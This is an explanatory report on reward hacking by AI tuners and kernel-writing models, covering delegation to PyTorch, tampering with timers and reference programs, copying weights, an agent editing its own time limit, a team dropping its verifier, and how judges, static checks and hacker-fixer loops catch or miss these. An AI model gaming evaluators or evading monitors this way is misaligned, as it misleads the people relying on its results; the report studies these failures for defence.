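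The deadline is part of this specification, since the evaluator rejects any policy that misses a deadline on the recorded histories of spot availability used for testing. In October, Cheng and colleagues reported savings that were 7% higher than Uniform Progress's on average and up to 16.7% higher on a single history. The December paper's headline figure of 35% is its best case, and its average of 6% is close to the earlier 7%.

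Both papers warn that testing on a single availability pattern produced policies that did worse on unseen workloads. The experiment offered in support compared a search that used 3% of the training data with one that used all of it. In the December appendix, Cheng and colleagues describe the savings curves as similar in shape, with the three methods they compared in the same order. The warning is reasonable, and Decima's results support it, but this experiment adds little evidence.

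A separate experiment varied the feedback given to the search. Policies cut costs by 7.7% when the search received only the overall cost, by 13.0% when it also received the five worst scenarios, and by 10.2% when it received full details of every history. Cheng and colleagues blame overfitting for the drop from 13.0% to 10.2%.

A mixture-of-experts language model contains many sub-networks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. Some experts are much busier than others, so a load balancer copies the busy ones and spreads the work over the GPUs. In the October paper, an unpublished program from a leading AI lab took 19.6 milliseconds to do this, and the evolved program took 3.7. That is a speedup of about 5, which matches the figure in the paper's text but not the 2 in its summary table.

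The December paper reports that a new program, found by a different search system, cut the time from 19.5 to 1.51 milliseconds, a 13-fold speedup. One line in that paper still gives the speedup as fivefold, and SIGOPS's *Let the Barbarians In*, a blog summary of the work, repeats both figures. The measured times support a fivefold speedup for the October program and a 13-fold speedup for the December one. Both figures apply to the balancing calculation, not the language model as a whole. If rebalancing ran once a minute, saving 18 milliseconds each time would free 0.03% of each minute.

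One candidate in the search for a better balancer achieved an excellent balance by giving zero weight to 97% of the experts. The researchers then required at least one copy of every expert. In another task, programs had to find cheap routes for copying data between clouds, and one cut the cost by 90% by not delivering some of the data. A third task was to place language models on GPUs with limited memory. One program deleted the variable that held the memory limit, caught the resulting error and continued running.

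Cheng and colleagues argue that such problems are easy to verify, for example by checking whether a load balancer schedules every task or whether a router forwards every packet. The balancer that dropped experts and the program that withheld data would have failed almost exactly these checks, which were easy to write but missing from the first evaluators.

The fourth task was to improve a team of language-model agents that write software. A language model counted the team's failures of coordination, memory and verification, and the score was 1 / (1 + number of failures). Some candidates skipped a stage of the evaluation and scored highly without doing the full task. In one search that could change the team's membership, the winning design removed the agent that verified the work, which also removed the chance of a verification failure. That design succeeded on 30% of programming tasks, compared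 with 40% for the original team and 53% for the best design from a more restricted search.

The researchers found that reward hacking was more frequent and subtler when the language model could rewrite a whole file. They recommend limiting edits to the code that needs to change. This would have protected the memory limit, but it would not have stopped the balancer from ignoring experts, because the balancer's function was to assign them.

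Cheng and colleagues used a language model to classify failures in 420 search records. About a third were programs that did not run or that exceeded their budget. Roughly half were searches that stopped making progress, for example by producing near-identical programs. The remaining sixth included reward hacking, overfitting, ignored constraints and trivial changes. Reward hacking was therefore a small share of the failures, but it matters more than that suggests because a program that exploits the evaluator can be selected as the best result, whereas programs that crash score low and are discarded.

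The simulator for scheduling database transactions assumes that every operation takes one unit of time. The December paper reports a 60% improvement over the best published method when the program knows all the transactions in advance. On a real database, one operation may read from memory and another from a much slower disk, so the best order in the simulator may not be the best in practice.

The weights in a score can matter just as much. In a task about reordering tables for a language model, *h* is the share of the input that the model can reuse from earlier rows, and *t* is the reordering program's run time in seconds. The October and December scores were

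0.5*h* + 0.5 / (1 + *t*) and 0.95*h* + 0.05 / (1 + *t*).

Cutting the run time from 3 seconds to 1 adds 0.125 to the first score, as much as raising *h* by 25 percentage points. In the second score, the same cut adds only as much as raising *h* by about 1.3 points. A search could therefore select different programs under the two formulas, even though the engineers' goal was the same. Cheng and colleagues had similar trouble deciding how much weight to give the load balancer's speed. They suggest that future systems could infer the weights from researchers' choices between pairs of solutions.

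### An estimate in place of a timed run

Trofin and colleagues designed MLGO, a system that trained a model to make compiler decisions, and planned to move from making programs smaller to making them faster. Training needs a huge number of measurements, and timing a program is slower and noisier than measuring its code size. They therefore preferred to avoid timed runs altogether and reward an estimate of speed.

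One of their planned estimates was for *register allocation*, in which the compiler decides which values to keep in the processor's few fast storage slots. When a value has to change place, the compiler adds a move instruction. The estimate adds up these moves, weighted by how often each part of the program runs:

cost = Σ (times the block runs × moves added to the block).

A move instruction in a loop that runs 1,000 times counts 1,000 times as much as one that runs once. For inlining, which copies a function's body into its caller, the plan was to combine the number of instructions executed with an estimate of how much fast cache memory the code needs. Both estimates require a profile, so, like profile-guided compilation, they depend on a well-chosen workload.

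Scoring candidates by an estimate replaces random noise with a bias that differs between candidates. Suppose a candidate removes 1,000 moves that take the processor almost no time and adds 400 that each wait 4 cycles for memory. The estimate falls by 600, but the program may become up to 1,600 cycles slower. A search that optimizes the estimate will favour candidates for which the estimate is too low.

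A rough estimate that is as quick to compute as an instruction count can still be worth using, because it allows a much wider search. That search may lead to a faster program, provided that someone eventually times the result.

### Staged evaluation

The obvious compromise is to run the tests that need the fewest resources first and the more demanding ones later. Cheng and colleagues call this a *cascading evaluator*. It starts with a simple cost model, moves through increasingly detailed simulators and then an emulator, and ends with the real system. They propose it as future work, and their own configuration of the search system OpenEvolve has the feature switched off. Google used a simple version when it tested a data-centre scheduling rule from AlphaEvolve in a simulator before deploying it.

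Screening candidates with faster, less exact tests can save a lot of time. Suppose a tuner proposes 10,000 candidates, and each takes 0.01 seconds to test in a cost model, 10 seconds in a simulator and an hour on the real system. Testing all of them on the real system would take more than a year on one machine. If the cost model tests all of them, the simulator tests the best 100 and the real system tests the best five, the total is a little over five hours.

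A later stage can test only the candidates that earlier stages pass. If two early stages each independently keep a good candidate 80% of the time, that candidate has a 64% chance of reaching the real system. Noise makes the early stages more likely to reject good candidates. GEPA, one of the Berkeley team's search systems, tests each new program on a small sample before running the full evaluation. On the noisy network simulation, it rejected 89% to 97% of proposals, and Cheng and colleagues warn that such a filter can reject good programs by chance.

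Early stages can also increase the share of exploits among the remaining candidates. Suppose 20 of the 10,000 candidates exploit a flaw shared by the cost model and the simulator, and therefore outscore all the others. Exploits will then fill all five places in the final test, which will reject them and leave the tuner with nothing to deliver. Engineers would have to repair the early stages and search again, or reserve some places in the final test for candidates chosen at random or for variety.

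A live trial can also be too slow to use in a search, though feasible for a few final candidates. Stalls in video streaming are rare, so Puffer needed a huge amount of viewing to tell similar controllers apart. A trial also exposes real users to any flaws in the candidate.

Testing in stages can expose a simulator's errors but miss requirements that were left out of the objective. A real GPU would run out of memory even if a program had deleted the limit from its simulator, and on a real cluster every unnecessary move Decima made would cause a delay. However, a database setting that risks losing data in a power failure would still perform best in a month-long live trial if the power stayed on, and a scheduler that starves a few large jobs would look excellent if the engineers monitored only the average. Each stage therefore needs its own checks for lost data, missed deadlines and the longest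 wait. Many of these checks take little enough computation to run in the first simulator, before the search has gone through thousands of rounds optimizing a score that omits them.

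## Whether judges, instructions and better models reduce gaming

Most of the repairs described so far close one gap in one evaluator. Engineers can also give instructions to the model that writes the candidates, train it differently, or have software or a second language model read each candidate's code. *Delegation* is a good test of these remedies. A model delegates when it is asked to write a kernel but calls the reference implementation or a vendor library instead. Correctness tests and timing can't catch this, because the output is correct and the timing is accurate, yet it defeats any attempt to train or test a model's ability to write kernels.

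### Delegation in Kevin's training

Baronio and colleagues saw delegation in early experiments for Kevin, which used small models, including one with 7 billion parameters. Some of the programs these models wrote copied the PyTorch reference. Others put a faulty CUDA kernel inside an error handler that called PyTorch whenever the kernel failed, and others inherited the reference's code and added nothing. A copy runs at the reference's speed, so it received a reward of 0.3 + 1 = 1.3. A genuine kernel with a speedup of 0.8 would have received only 1.1.

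Baronio and colleagues argue that reward hacking typically emerges when a task is too hard for the model. They attribute this to the training method, which scores each attempt by subtracting the average reward for the task from the attempt's reward and dividing by the standard deviation. This score, called the *advantage*, determines how strongly training reinforces the attempt.

Suppose a model makes 16 attempts at a task: 15 fail and one copies the reference. The copy's advantage is about 3.9, so training reinforces it strongly. If eight of the failures had instead been genuine kernels with a reward of 1.6, the copy's advantage would have been about 0.5, compared with 0.9 for each genuine kernel.

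The team therefore switched to a stronger model, QwQ-32B, which also relied on PyTorch, though for less of the work. On tasks that chain several operations, it wrote kernels for simple steps such as ReLU but used PyTorch for the convolution, the step most worth optimizing.

This partial delegation also fits the argument about ability. Suppose replacing the ReLU always works and gives a speedup of 1.02, for a reward of 1.32. Rewriting the convolution would give a speedup of 2 and a reward of 2.3, but the model succeeds only 40% of the time, so its average reward is 0.92. The model earns a higher average reward by leaving the convolution alone until its success rate exceeds 57%. A stronger model will attempt more of the hard steps, but delegation will still earn a higher reward on some tasks.

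The paper does not report how often either model delegated, so the benefit of the stronger one is unknown. Later evidence on Kevin doesn't clearly support the argument. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had Kevin write the code for 50 KernelBench tasks in *StitchCUDA*, a system of several cooperating agents. Kevin gamed at least one attempt on 10 of the 20 easiest tasks, 8 of the 20 intermediate ones and 4 of the 10 hardest. The share did not rise with difficulty, as it should have if difficulty were the main cause of gaming.

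### Instructions and rubrics

In that experiment, the prompts required at least one custom kernel and prohibited copying PyTorch's functions or hardcoding the output. Each model had 15 rounds per task. CUDA experts then looked for programs that consisted only of PyTorch code or contained a hardcoded answer.

| Model that wrote the code | Tasks with a hack in at least one round | Tasks with a hack in every round |
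|---|---|---|
| Kevin | 22 of 50 | 4 |
| Qwen3-32B, no kernel training | 10 of 50 | 0 |
| Qwen3-32B, trained on correctness and speed | 16 of 50 | 0 |
| Qwen3-32B, trained with a rubric as well | 8 of 50 | 0 |

(One sentence in the paper gives 10 for the model trained on correctness and speed, but its counts for the three levels add up to 16.)

The instructions did not stop the hacks. They may have made hacks less frequent, but the paper does not give a comparable count for prompts without the instructions. Gallego's kernels had already shown that a model can follow such a rule literally and still defeat its purpose.

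Other models identify a rule and break it anyway. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* describes such behaviour in AISI's cybersecurity tests. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol flagged prohibited actions as concerning and then carried them out. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview recognized the rules but treated exceptions as acceptable. Clearer wording would not help in these cases. Asking a model to review its own work is also unreliable, since self-critique lowered the hacking rate on one of Weco AI's two benchmarks and raised it on the other.

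The rubric in the table's last row changes the training reward. A language model gives each program four scores from 1 to 5, for avoiding hacks, using advanced techniques, replacing many of the operations, and following the task or feedback. The scores are combined into a number *q* between −0.5 and 0.5. If *s* is the speedup, a correct program without a major hack earns

*R* = min( (*s* + 0.3) × (1 + *q*), 5 ),

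and any other program earns 0. Take two correct programs with a speedup of 1.02. One replaces only a ReLU and averages 2 on the rubric, so *q* is −0.25 and the reward is 0.99. The other replaces most of the operations and averages 4, so it earns 1.65. Kevin's formula would have given both programs 1.32.

Training on correctness and speed alone seems to have made Qwen3-32B game more of the 50 tasks (16 instead of 10), and adding the rubric seems to have lowered the count to 8. With so few tasks, either change could be due to chance, and the difference between 8 and 10 means little. Kevin gamed 22 tasks, but this result is harder to interpret because Kevin was trained from a different base model.

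The rubric's advantage is clearer in the quality of the programs. On an NVIDIA H200, the rubric-trained model solved nine of the ten hardest tasks, with a mean speedup of 1.50, while the untrained model solved three, with a mean of 0.24. Training with the rubric therefore made the model much better at the tasks without increasing the number it gamed.

Capping the reward at 5 also weakens the incentive to produce huge false speedups. It does not discourage delegation, which earns its reward at a speedup of about 1.

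### Rules that search the code

Baronio and colleagues responded to delegation with simple text checks. A program received no reward if it contained one of PyTorch's neural-network operators or the Python keywords "try", "except" or "pass". Such checks take almost no time, but they can reject a legitimate program that needs an error handler and miss one that inherits the reference's code without using the word "pass". Li, Zhang and colleagues tried similar checks in their training and found that strict ones could reject correct programs, while loose ones missed subtle hacks such as hardcoded answers.

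*Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (Tehrani, Emara and colleagues, 2026) describes a more careful check, which researchers at the company Makora used when training GPT-5 to write kernels in Triton, a Python-based language for GPU programs. The check, called *static reachability analysis*, examines the program without running it. It lists every custom kernel in the code, then starts at the program's entry point and follows each function or class name it finds into the code for that function or class, until it finds no new names. If this search never reaches the name of a custom kernel, the program receives no reward.

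Tehrani and colleagues observed six types of hack. The last column of the table follows from how the check works.

| Hack | What the program does | Does the check reject it? |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline kernel | Calls the PyTorch operator directly | Yes, unless it also mentions a custom kernel |
| Forgotten kernel | Defines a kernel but never calls it | Yes, unless it uses another one |
| Ghost optimization | Puts the kernel in a branch that never runs | No |
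| Identity kernel | Gets the answer from PyTorch and copies it with a custom kernel | No |
| No-op kernel | Uses custom kernels to add zeros or multiply by ones | No |
| Unused output | Runs a custom kernel and ignores its result | No |

The check shows only that the code mentions a custom kernel along some path from the entry point, not that the GPU runs the kernel or that the answer depends on it. KernelAudit's experiment with random noise would expose an identity kernel, because the copied answer would be noise.

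### What judges catch and miss

Tehrani and colleagues used a language model, GPT-5, as a *judge* to find the hacks that pass the reachability check. The judge reads the code and classifies it as a hack or not. Its prompt lists the known types of hack and allows it to report an unknown one. Unlike a text search, a judge can detect that adding zeros to an array changes nothing, even if the code uses unfamiliar names.

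The judge was the same model that the team was training, so it may have had the same blind spots as the model it checked. The paper reports neither the judge's error rate nor the frequency of hacks before and after training. The share of kernels that were correct on the first attempt rose from 43.7% to 77.0%. This shows that the model could learn under these checks, but it doesn't show how much gaming the checks missed.

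Other teams have measured part of a judge's error. Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, asked three language models to cheat on 1,968 command-line tasks. The models passed the tests 4,848 times, and a judge classified 75% of those passes as hacks. The researchers checked 49 task environments by hand and found no false accusations, although a judge that was wrong in 6% of environments would still have about a 5% chance of that result. They report no similar check of the passes the judge classified as legitimate, so the number of missed hacks is unknown.

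AISI tested its monitor on examples of cheating that people had identified, to estimate how often the monitor misses cheating. This estimate could be too low, since the examples include only cheating that people found. AISI treats its published cheating rates as lower bounds because the monitor may overlook some cases.

Judges are most useful when a requirement is visible in the code but not in the output. One of the seven difficult kernel tasks in *KernelBench-Hard* (Arledge, 2026) asks for a softmax with Kahan compensation, which tracks the rounding error in each addition and corrects for it in the next. Kernels that leave out the compensation run about twice as fast. A reader can see the omission in the code, but the kernels still pass the correctness test because the numerical errors appear only at extreme magnitudes that the test doesn't include.

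Another task is to multiply matrices using 8-bit numbers. Agents can reach 80% to 90% of peak speed by skipping the required conversion to 8 bits and using a 16-bit format instead. According to Arledge, the judge catches some of these kernels but not all.

Other faults are hard to see in the code. In Wafer's *Case Study* (2026), a kernel that combined a linear layer, dropout and softmax had a measured speedup of 104x while reading meaningless data from memory. It passed every check until the company added its determinism check. A kernel can read invalid memory on some chips or input sizes and not others, so a judge that sees only the source code may lack the information to detect the fault. The same is true of Gallego's carry-less multiplication kernel, whose tables overflowed the registers. Finding such faults requires running the kernel on other inputs or hardware.

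A second model can also help the first one take a shortcut. One KernelBench task subtracts the mean from a list that contains a single number, so the result is always zero. Li, Zhang and colleagues found that their planning agent sometimes detected this and instructed the coding agent to fill the output with zeros. The verifying agent then reported a significant speedup. The agents were assigned to make the program fast and correct, which did not require them to object to the shortcut. The researchers fixed the task.

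Judges can intervene during training as well as score the results. According to the third-party wiki jc-aiwiki, the Chinese developer Z.ai trained GLM-5.2 with a broad rule-based filter followed by a judge that assesses the model's intent. When they detect a hack, the system blocks the action, returns dummy data, and lets the attempt continue. The model gains nothing from the blocked action, but training can still use the rest of the attempt.

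People still do much of the checking. In a 2026 funding proposal for KernelBench-Hard, Arledge writes that every result must pass an audit with the help of a judge before it appears on the leaderboard, and that several impressive results failed. The requested budget was $15,000 for six months of work, including $5,000 for Arledge's own time, most of which goes into these audits.

### Evaluators that repair themselves

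A language model can look for weaknesses in the evaluator in advance instead of judging each candidate. Zhong and colleagues automated this with three roles. A *hacker* tries to get a high score without doing the task, a *fixer* changes the evaluator to block the exploit, and a *solver* checks that an honest solution still passes. The cycle repeats until the hacker fails or the budget runs out. The hacker may read the evaluator's code, and fixes for one task can be applied to other tasks that use the same evaluator.

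They ran this process on the 100 single-operation tasks in KernelBench, with Gemini 3 Flash as both hacker and fixer. In one exploit, the hacker raised the speedup by slowing down the reference program. It found the program in memory and made it perform extra matrix multiplications before each timed run, for a reported speedup of 93,862. A hacker that could not see the evaluator's code never found this exploit in 49 attempts on the same task.

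The researchers then attacked the repaired evaluator with stronger models. When given descriptions of 15 known exploits, Gemini 3.1 Pro had a success rate of 62% before the repair and 0% after it. Without the descriptions, the rate fell from 76% to 0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 61% to 0% for Claude Opus 4.7.

An attack counted as successful only if the reported speedup was at least 12, so these figures cover only large false speedups. A program that delegates to PyTorch and reports a speedup of about 1 would not count, even if it did almost none of the work itself. The zeros are therefore strong evidence about the clock and the correctness test but almost no evidence about delegation.

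The repaired evaluator also rejected every honest kernel that the two stronger models wrote. The fixer had blocked the PyTorch function that loads custom CUDA code. Nobody noticed because, to save time, Zhong and colleagues had used the reference implementation as the solver, and it never calls that function. They then showed the fixer the failures and had it relax two of the defences. After that, 98% of Gemini's honest kernels and 92% of Claude's passed, about as many as before the repairs, and the attacks still failed.

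When the researchers relaxed the defences in the same way in an earlier version of the evaluator, Gemini's success rate without hints rose from 0% to 61%. The later version had other defences that made up for the relaxed ones.

The method was less effective on 77 varied command-line tasks. Known exploits succeeded 39% of the time after the repairs, down from 50%, and the share of honest attempts that passed fell from 76% to 65%. Some of these tasks have requirements that are impossible to check. One asks the agent to overwrite a file several times before deleting it, but inside the test container this leaves the same traces as simply deleting the file. Kernel evaluators are easier to repair because many tasks share the same code, but the repairs still cover only the exploits that the hacker finds.

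### Fewer cases or better-hidden ones

The newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks, according to a report covered in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026). Yet every frontier model that AISI tested tried to cheat on its cybersecurity evaluations, according to The Decoder. Those evaluations did not involve writing kernels, so models could behave quite differently on kernel tasks.

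The newest models' lower rates may mean that better training is solving the problem. Strong models also have less need to delegate because they can do the work honestly. Arledge reports that Claude Fable 5 produced the benchmark's first genuine single-launch *megakernel*, which performs a whole chain of operations in one kernel, and that it ran 18.7 times as fast as the reference.

The other reading is that the remaining cases are harder to detect. The Decoder reports AISI's warning that more capable models could find such methods, which could do more harm when they work. Kevin's history somewhat supports this view, since the small model copied the whole reference, while the larger one included a working ReLU kernel that hid its delegation. The attack that slowed down the reference was subtler still, but Zhong and colleagues had told that model to cheat, so the attack is evidence that the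 model could cheat this way, but not that it would without being told to.

Hidden cheating is unlikely to explain a very large drop in a measured cheating rate, but it could explain a smaller one. Suppose an older model cheats in 50% of runs and a test catches every case. If a newer model cheats just as often but its measured rate is 1%, the test must be missing 98% of its cheating. If both models cheat in only 4% of runs, the test has to miss 75% of the newer model's cheating to produce the same 1%, which is possible if that model's methods are subtle.

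If tests catch the newest models cheating far less often, some of the improvement is probably real, though its size is uncertain. Even a low rate of cheating can be a problem for a tuner, because a long search will select a hack that the judge misses if the hack's false score beats every legitimate one.

The number of gaming cases a judge flags falls both when models game less often and when their gaming becomes harder to detect. To measure how much each contributes, auditors would have to give older and newer models the same kernel tasks and examine a random sample of the accepted programs by hand, including those the judge did not flag.

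## Optimizers that change the machines they run on

A program that tunes computing systems also runs on one. The hardware and software that run the tuner and its evaluator are their *substrate*, and a candidate can involve it in three distinct ways. A candidate that shares a process or machine with the evaluator may interfere with the score. A candidate may also rely on unspecified physical properties of the hardware. Finally, engineers may install the winning candidate in the infrastructure that trains later models, including the model behind the tuner.

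### Candidates that share a machine with the evaluator

The AI Scientist, which Sakana AI released in August 2024, uses language models to devise a machine-learning experiment, write and run the code, and write a paper about the results. The company limited how long each experiment could take. *The AI Scientist* (2024) reports that when some experiments exceeded the limit, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiment faster.

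Two other incidents were closer to ordinary bugs. In one run, the system wrote code that relaunched itself, and the number of running processes grew until someone intervened. In another, it saved a copy of the model after every training step and filled nearly a terabyte of storage. Both changes used up the machine's resources, and neither seems to have improved the system's results.

Sakana AI's announcement, *The AI Scientist*, shows the system trying to extend an experiment's time limit by editing its own experiment script. The edit may have had no effect, because in the code that Sakana released, a separate program launches the script and enforces the limit. Sakana recommends *sandboxing* such a system, which means running it in a container with restricted internet access and limited storage.

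METR tested early versions of OpenAI's o3 in 2025, and OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card* (2025) summarizes the results. METR detected reward hacking in about 1% of all task attempts. One task from RE-Bench, METR's set of AI research problems, asked the model to speed up a GPU operation. In 5 of 24 runs, o3 successfully tampered with the scoring function, for example by altering the timer. With so few runs, the true rate for this task could be anywhere from about 9% to 40%.

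The 1% average also hides large differences between tasks. Zhong and colleagues cite a METR figure of 30.4% for o3 on RE-Bench as a whole. *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results*, a small independent replication, reports a rate close to 100% on one RE-Bench task.

That task was to speed up a script that fine-tunes (further trains) an existing language model. The new script had to produce almost the same weights (the model's numerical parameters) as the original. The evaluator added up the differences between the two sets of weights and accepted any total below 5.3. But the agent had access to the reference weights, so a script could copy them and skip the training. A perfect copy has a total difference of 0, so it passes by a wider margin than a real training run with small rounding differences.

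In the replication, a language-model judge classified all ten of o3's runs as reward hacking. In one run, o3 wrote, "Real training is unnecessary for scoring." Neither telling it not to copy the reference model nor giving it a longer, clearer prompt made a difference. A warning that cheating would lead to disqualification reduced the count to three runs in ten. A drop that large is unlikely to be chance, but the replication tested several prompts and checked its judge on only a few examples.

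A 30% chance of copying the weights on each attempt is still high for a tuner that keeps the best of several attempts. Five attempts have an 83% chance of including at least one copy, and the copy will almost certainly be the fastest. A better remedy is to run the submitted script on new training data, for which no finished weights exist. METR also gave successful hacks a score of zero when it estimated o3's abilities, so that the hacks would not inflate the estimate.

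### Circuits that use unspecified physics

Engineers can find some exploits by reading the code, and can block them by removing the reference weights or protecting the timer. Experiments with evolved electronics in the 1990s and early 2000s produced exploits that did not appear in any code or circuit diagram.

In *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, Thompson (1996) used a genetic algorithm to design a circuit on a physical field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip with a grid of small logic cells that software can rewire. The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone using at most 100 cells and no clock. This is difficult because each cell responds within a few nanoseconds, while one cycle of the tones lasts 1 or 0.1 milliseconds.

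The evaluator played ten half-second bursts of sound to each circuit, each burst being one of two tones, and measured the circuit's average output voltage. A circuit scored high if its average for one tone differed greatly from its average for the other. At 50 circuits per generation and 5 seconds per circuit, testing 5,000 generations took about two weeks.

The measuring electronics responded slightly differently to the two tones, so a circuit that passed its input straight to its output earned some credit. At first, the search got stuck on these useless circuits, until Thompson adjusted the scoring formula to give them zero.

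The final circuit distinguished the tones perfectly. To find out how, Thompson held the output of one cell after another constant and checked whether the circuit's performance changed. Only 32 cells affected it. Some of them had no connected path to the circuit's output, yet holding them constant made the circuit perform worse. Thompson suspected that they influenced their neighbours through the power supply or through electromagnetic coupling.

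The circuit worked across the temperature range of about 10°C in which it had evolved, but it made errors when Thompson warmed the chip to 43°C with a light bulb or cooled it to 23.5°C by opening the laboratory windows. When he moved the final population of circuits to another part of the same chip, the best one lost about 7% of its score. A different member of the population came within 0.1% of a perfect score there, and another 100 generations of evolution restored perfect performance.

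This is a brittle configuration rather than gaming, because the circuit did the task and Thompson had deliberately let the search use any physical property of the chip. Thompson proposed testing each circuit on about ten chips from different batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages. TUNA later tested database settings on several cloud machines in much the same way.

*The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes a clearer case of gaming. The goal was to build a 25 kHz oscillator, a circuit that generates a steady signal, from ten transistors and no capacitors. Networks of transistors rarely oscillate by chance, so Layzell gave the search an easier starting point by also rewarding a strong output signal, even if it was only noise.

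Half of the 20 searches produced an oscillator at the right frequency. But some circuits with high scores did not oscillate stably. They used tracks on the printed circuit board as an aerial and amplified radio signals from computers in the laboratory. The evaluator took 20 samples over 2 milliseconds, and the signals were steady enough over that time to earn a good score.

Without the nearby computers, these circuits would have had no signal to amplify. Although a genetic algorithm has no concept of a radio, the circuits meet the behavioural definition of gaming because they got their score in a way that defeated the purpose of the task.

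The measuring equipment could also become part of a circuit. In earlier experiments, some circuits worked only while an oscilloscope was attached, because they used it as an electrical path to ground. Some of the oscillators stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby workbench. Simulated copies of the oscillators did not oscillate. Bird and Layzell point out that a simulator contains only the interactions its programmers put in, so it would have ruled out the radio but would also have left out effects that the working circuits relied on.

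Digital hardware suppresses most such effects, so a GPU kernel's output doesn't normally depend on nearby equipment such as a soldering iron. Its run time is more sensitive to the state of the machine. Chips slow down when they get hot, and Mytkowicz and colleagues found that memory layout alone could reverse the result of a compiler comparison. The stale-memory kernels also depended on which block of memory PyTorch would reuse next, which no specification covered.

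### Changes to the systems that train later models

AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini models, and Google has used it to improve the systems that train them. It produced a scheduling rule for Borg, which assigns jobs to machines in Google's data centres. Novikov and colleagues reported that by May 2025 the rule had been in production for over a year and recovered an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources. AlphaEvolve also made a matrix-multiplication kernel 23% faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%.

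Running 1.23 times as fast cuts a kernel's running time by about 19%, so these two kernel figures are consistent if the kernel used to take about 5% of training time. A third change removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit in a coming generation of TPUs, and the changed circuit was tested to confirm that it still worked correctly.

A year later, in a May 2026 update, Novikov and colleagues described AlphaEvolve as a regular tool in TPU design. In two days it had found better cache replacement policies, the rules for which data to discard when fast memory is full. Similar work used to take people months. It also suggested compiler strategies that cut the storage space software takes up by nearly 9%, and it reduced extra disk writes in Google's Spanner database by 20%. The update gives no new figure for Gemini's training time.

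The gains from 2025 are valuable at Google's scale but too small to produce rapid self-improvement. If all the recovered computing power went into training, then together with the shorter training time it would allow about 1.7% more training in the same period (1.007 / 0.99). If every generation of models brought another gain of that size, doubling the amount of training would take about 41 generations.

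AlphaEvolve has also helped design *probes*, small classifiers that examine a language model by reading its internal activity. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a single large run that generated and tested about 2,500 designs. The researchers typically started with a small run, checked the results on held-out measures, and investigated why those scores were lower than the ones AlphaEvolve had optimized. They also repeated each evaluation with several random seeds to reduce noise. A probe that fits its test too closely can do more harm than a slow kernel, because people may rely on the probe to find problems in later models.

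### A tuner that takes its neighbours' cache

So far it has been fairly clear whose purpose a tuner was supposed to serve, but it is less clear when several customers share a machine. Their programs often share a processor's cache, sometimes with no limit on how much each may use.

In an invented example, services A and B belong to different companies and run on one host. Each takes 10 milliseconds to answer a request. A's owner runs a tuner, which finds a version of A that keeps a large table in the cache. This pushes B's data out into slower memory. B's owner then runs a similar tuner.

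| Which services use the large table | Time for A | Time for B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10 ms | 10 ms |
| A only | 8 ms | 13 ms |
| A and B | 11 ms | 11 ms |

A's owner wanted a faster service and got one, so A's tuner has not gamed its owner's specification. B's owner has suffered a loss but never gave A's tuner a specification to game. Economists would call this loss an *externality*, a harm that falls on someone outside the transaction.

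The host's operator may see it differently. If both services get the same number of requests, their combined time has risen from 20 to 21 milliseconds. If the operator had run the tuner to make the whole machine faster but scored only A, the same change would be gaming, because it raises the score and defeats the operator's purpose. The same is true for a company that owns the tuner, both services and the host.

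B's tuner recovers part of B's lost speed by slowing A, and the combined time rises again, to 22 milliseconds. It correctly reports a speedup of 1.18 (13 / 11), just as A's tuner correctly reported a speedup of 1.25 (10 / 8), but both services are now 10% slower than at the start. Each owner has a reason to keep the large table, because giving it up alone would raise that owner's time from 11 to 13 milliseconds.

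A's owner can be misled too, if the evaluator runs the candidate and the reference side by side. Suppose each takes 10 milliseconds alone, but when they run together, the candidate still takes 10 and slows the reference to 13 by crowding it out of the cache. The evaluator then reports a speedup of 1.3 for a program that is no faster. Tournaments that run candidates side by side, like Roy and colleagues', carry the same risk.

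The operator could use hardware controls to reserve part of the cache for each service, but some of the cache would then sit idle when one service needs little. Alternatively, the evaluator could include the neighbours' run times in the score. It would then have to test each candidate next to realistic neighbours, and a candidate that suits one set of neighbours may be bad for another.

### How errors could accumulate

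A false speedup in a benchmark is mostly a problem for the people who believe it. The worry about tuners that improve AI infrastructure is that one bad change could make the next one harder to detect. The argument has four steps:

1. Candidates can affect their scores by routes other than real improvement.
2. A search keeps whatever scores well, by whichever route.
3. Engineers install accepted changes in the systems that build and measure later models.
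4. Errors can therefore accumulate from one round of tuning to the next.

Isolation is the main answer to the first premise. A sandbox can keep a candidate away from the evaluator's files and timer. But hiding the evaluator's code is not enough. Zhong and colleagues asked language models that could not see this code to cheat on command-line tasks, and the models still found exploits for 16% of the tasks.

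The automated repairs that stopped every attack on the kernel evaluator were less effective here. They cut Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate at finding its own exploits only from 39% to 17%. Isolation also doesn't fix a narrow workload or a missing requirement, because the evaluator must still judge even a perfectly isolated candidate by how it runs on some hardware and what it outputs.

Isolation can also keep an agent's changes from accumulating. In one of the command-line tasks, an agent had to set up a virtual display with three resolutions. Some agents instead replaced the system command that lists a display's resolutions with a script that printed the right three. Every later program that called the command on that machine would get a false answer unless engineers deleted the machine after the test and started a clean one.

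**Better training** addresses the second premise, because a search cannot select an exploit that no model proposes. But it has to make exploits very rare. In a search through 6,000 candidates, cutting the exploit rate from 1% to 0.01% still leaves a 45% chance of at least one exploit, and whether the search selects it depends on the evaluator. Training does not help with a genetic algorithm like Thompson's or with a Bayesian optimizer, since neither contains a model that could learn what its designers want.

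Google's own reports support the third premise, since AlphaEvolve's changes have reached the company's schedulers, kernels and chips. Cheng and colleagues expect such methods to create a virtuous cycle in which AI improves AI systems and progress compounds. Faults could also carry over from one cycle to the next, but their effects depend on whether they occur in systems that build models or systems that measure them. A kernel that wastes electricity makes the next model more expensive without affecting how anyone tests the next kernel, while a faulty compiler, reference program or judge can affect which candidates the next search accepts.

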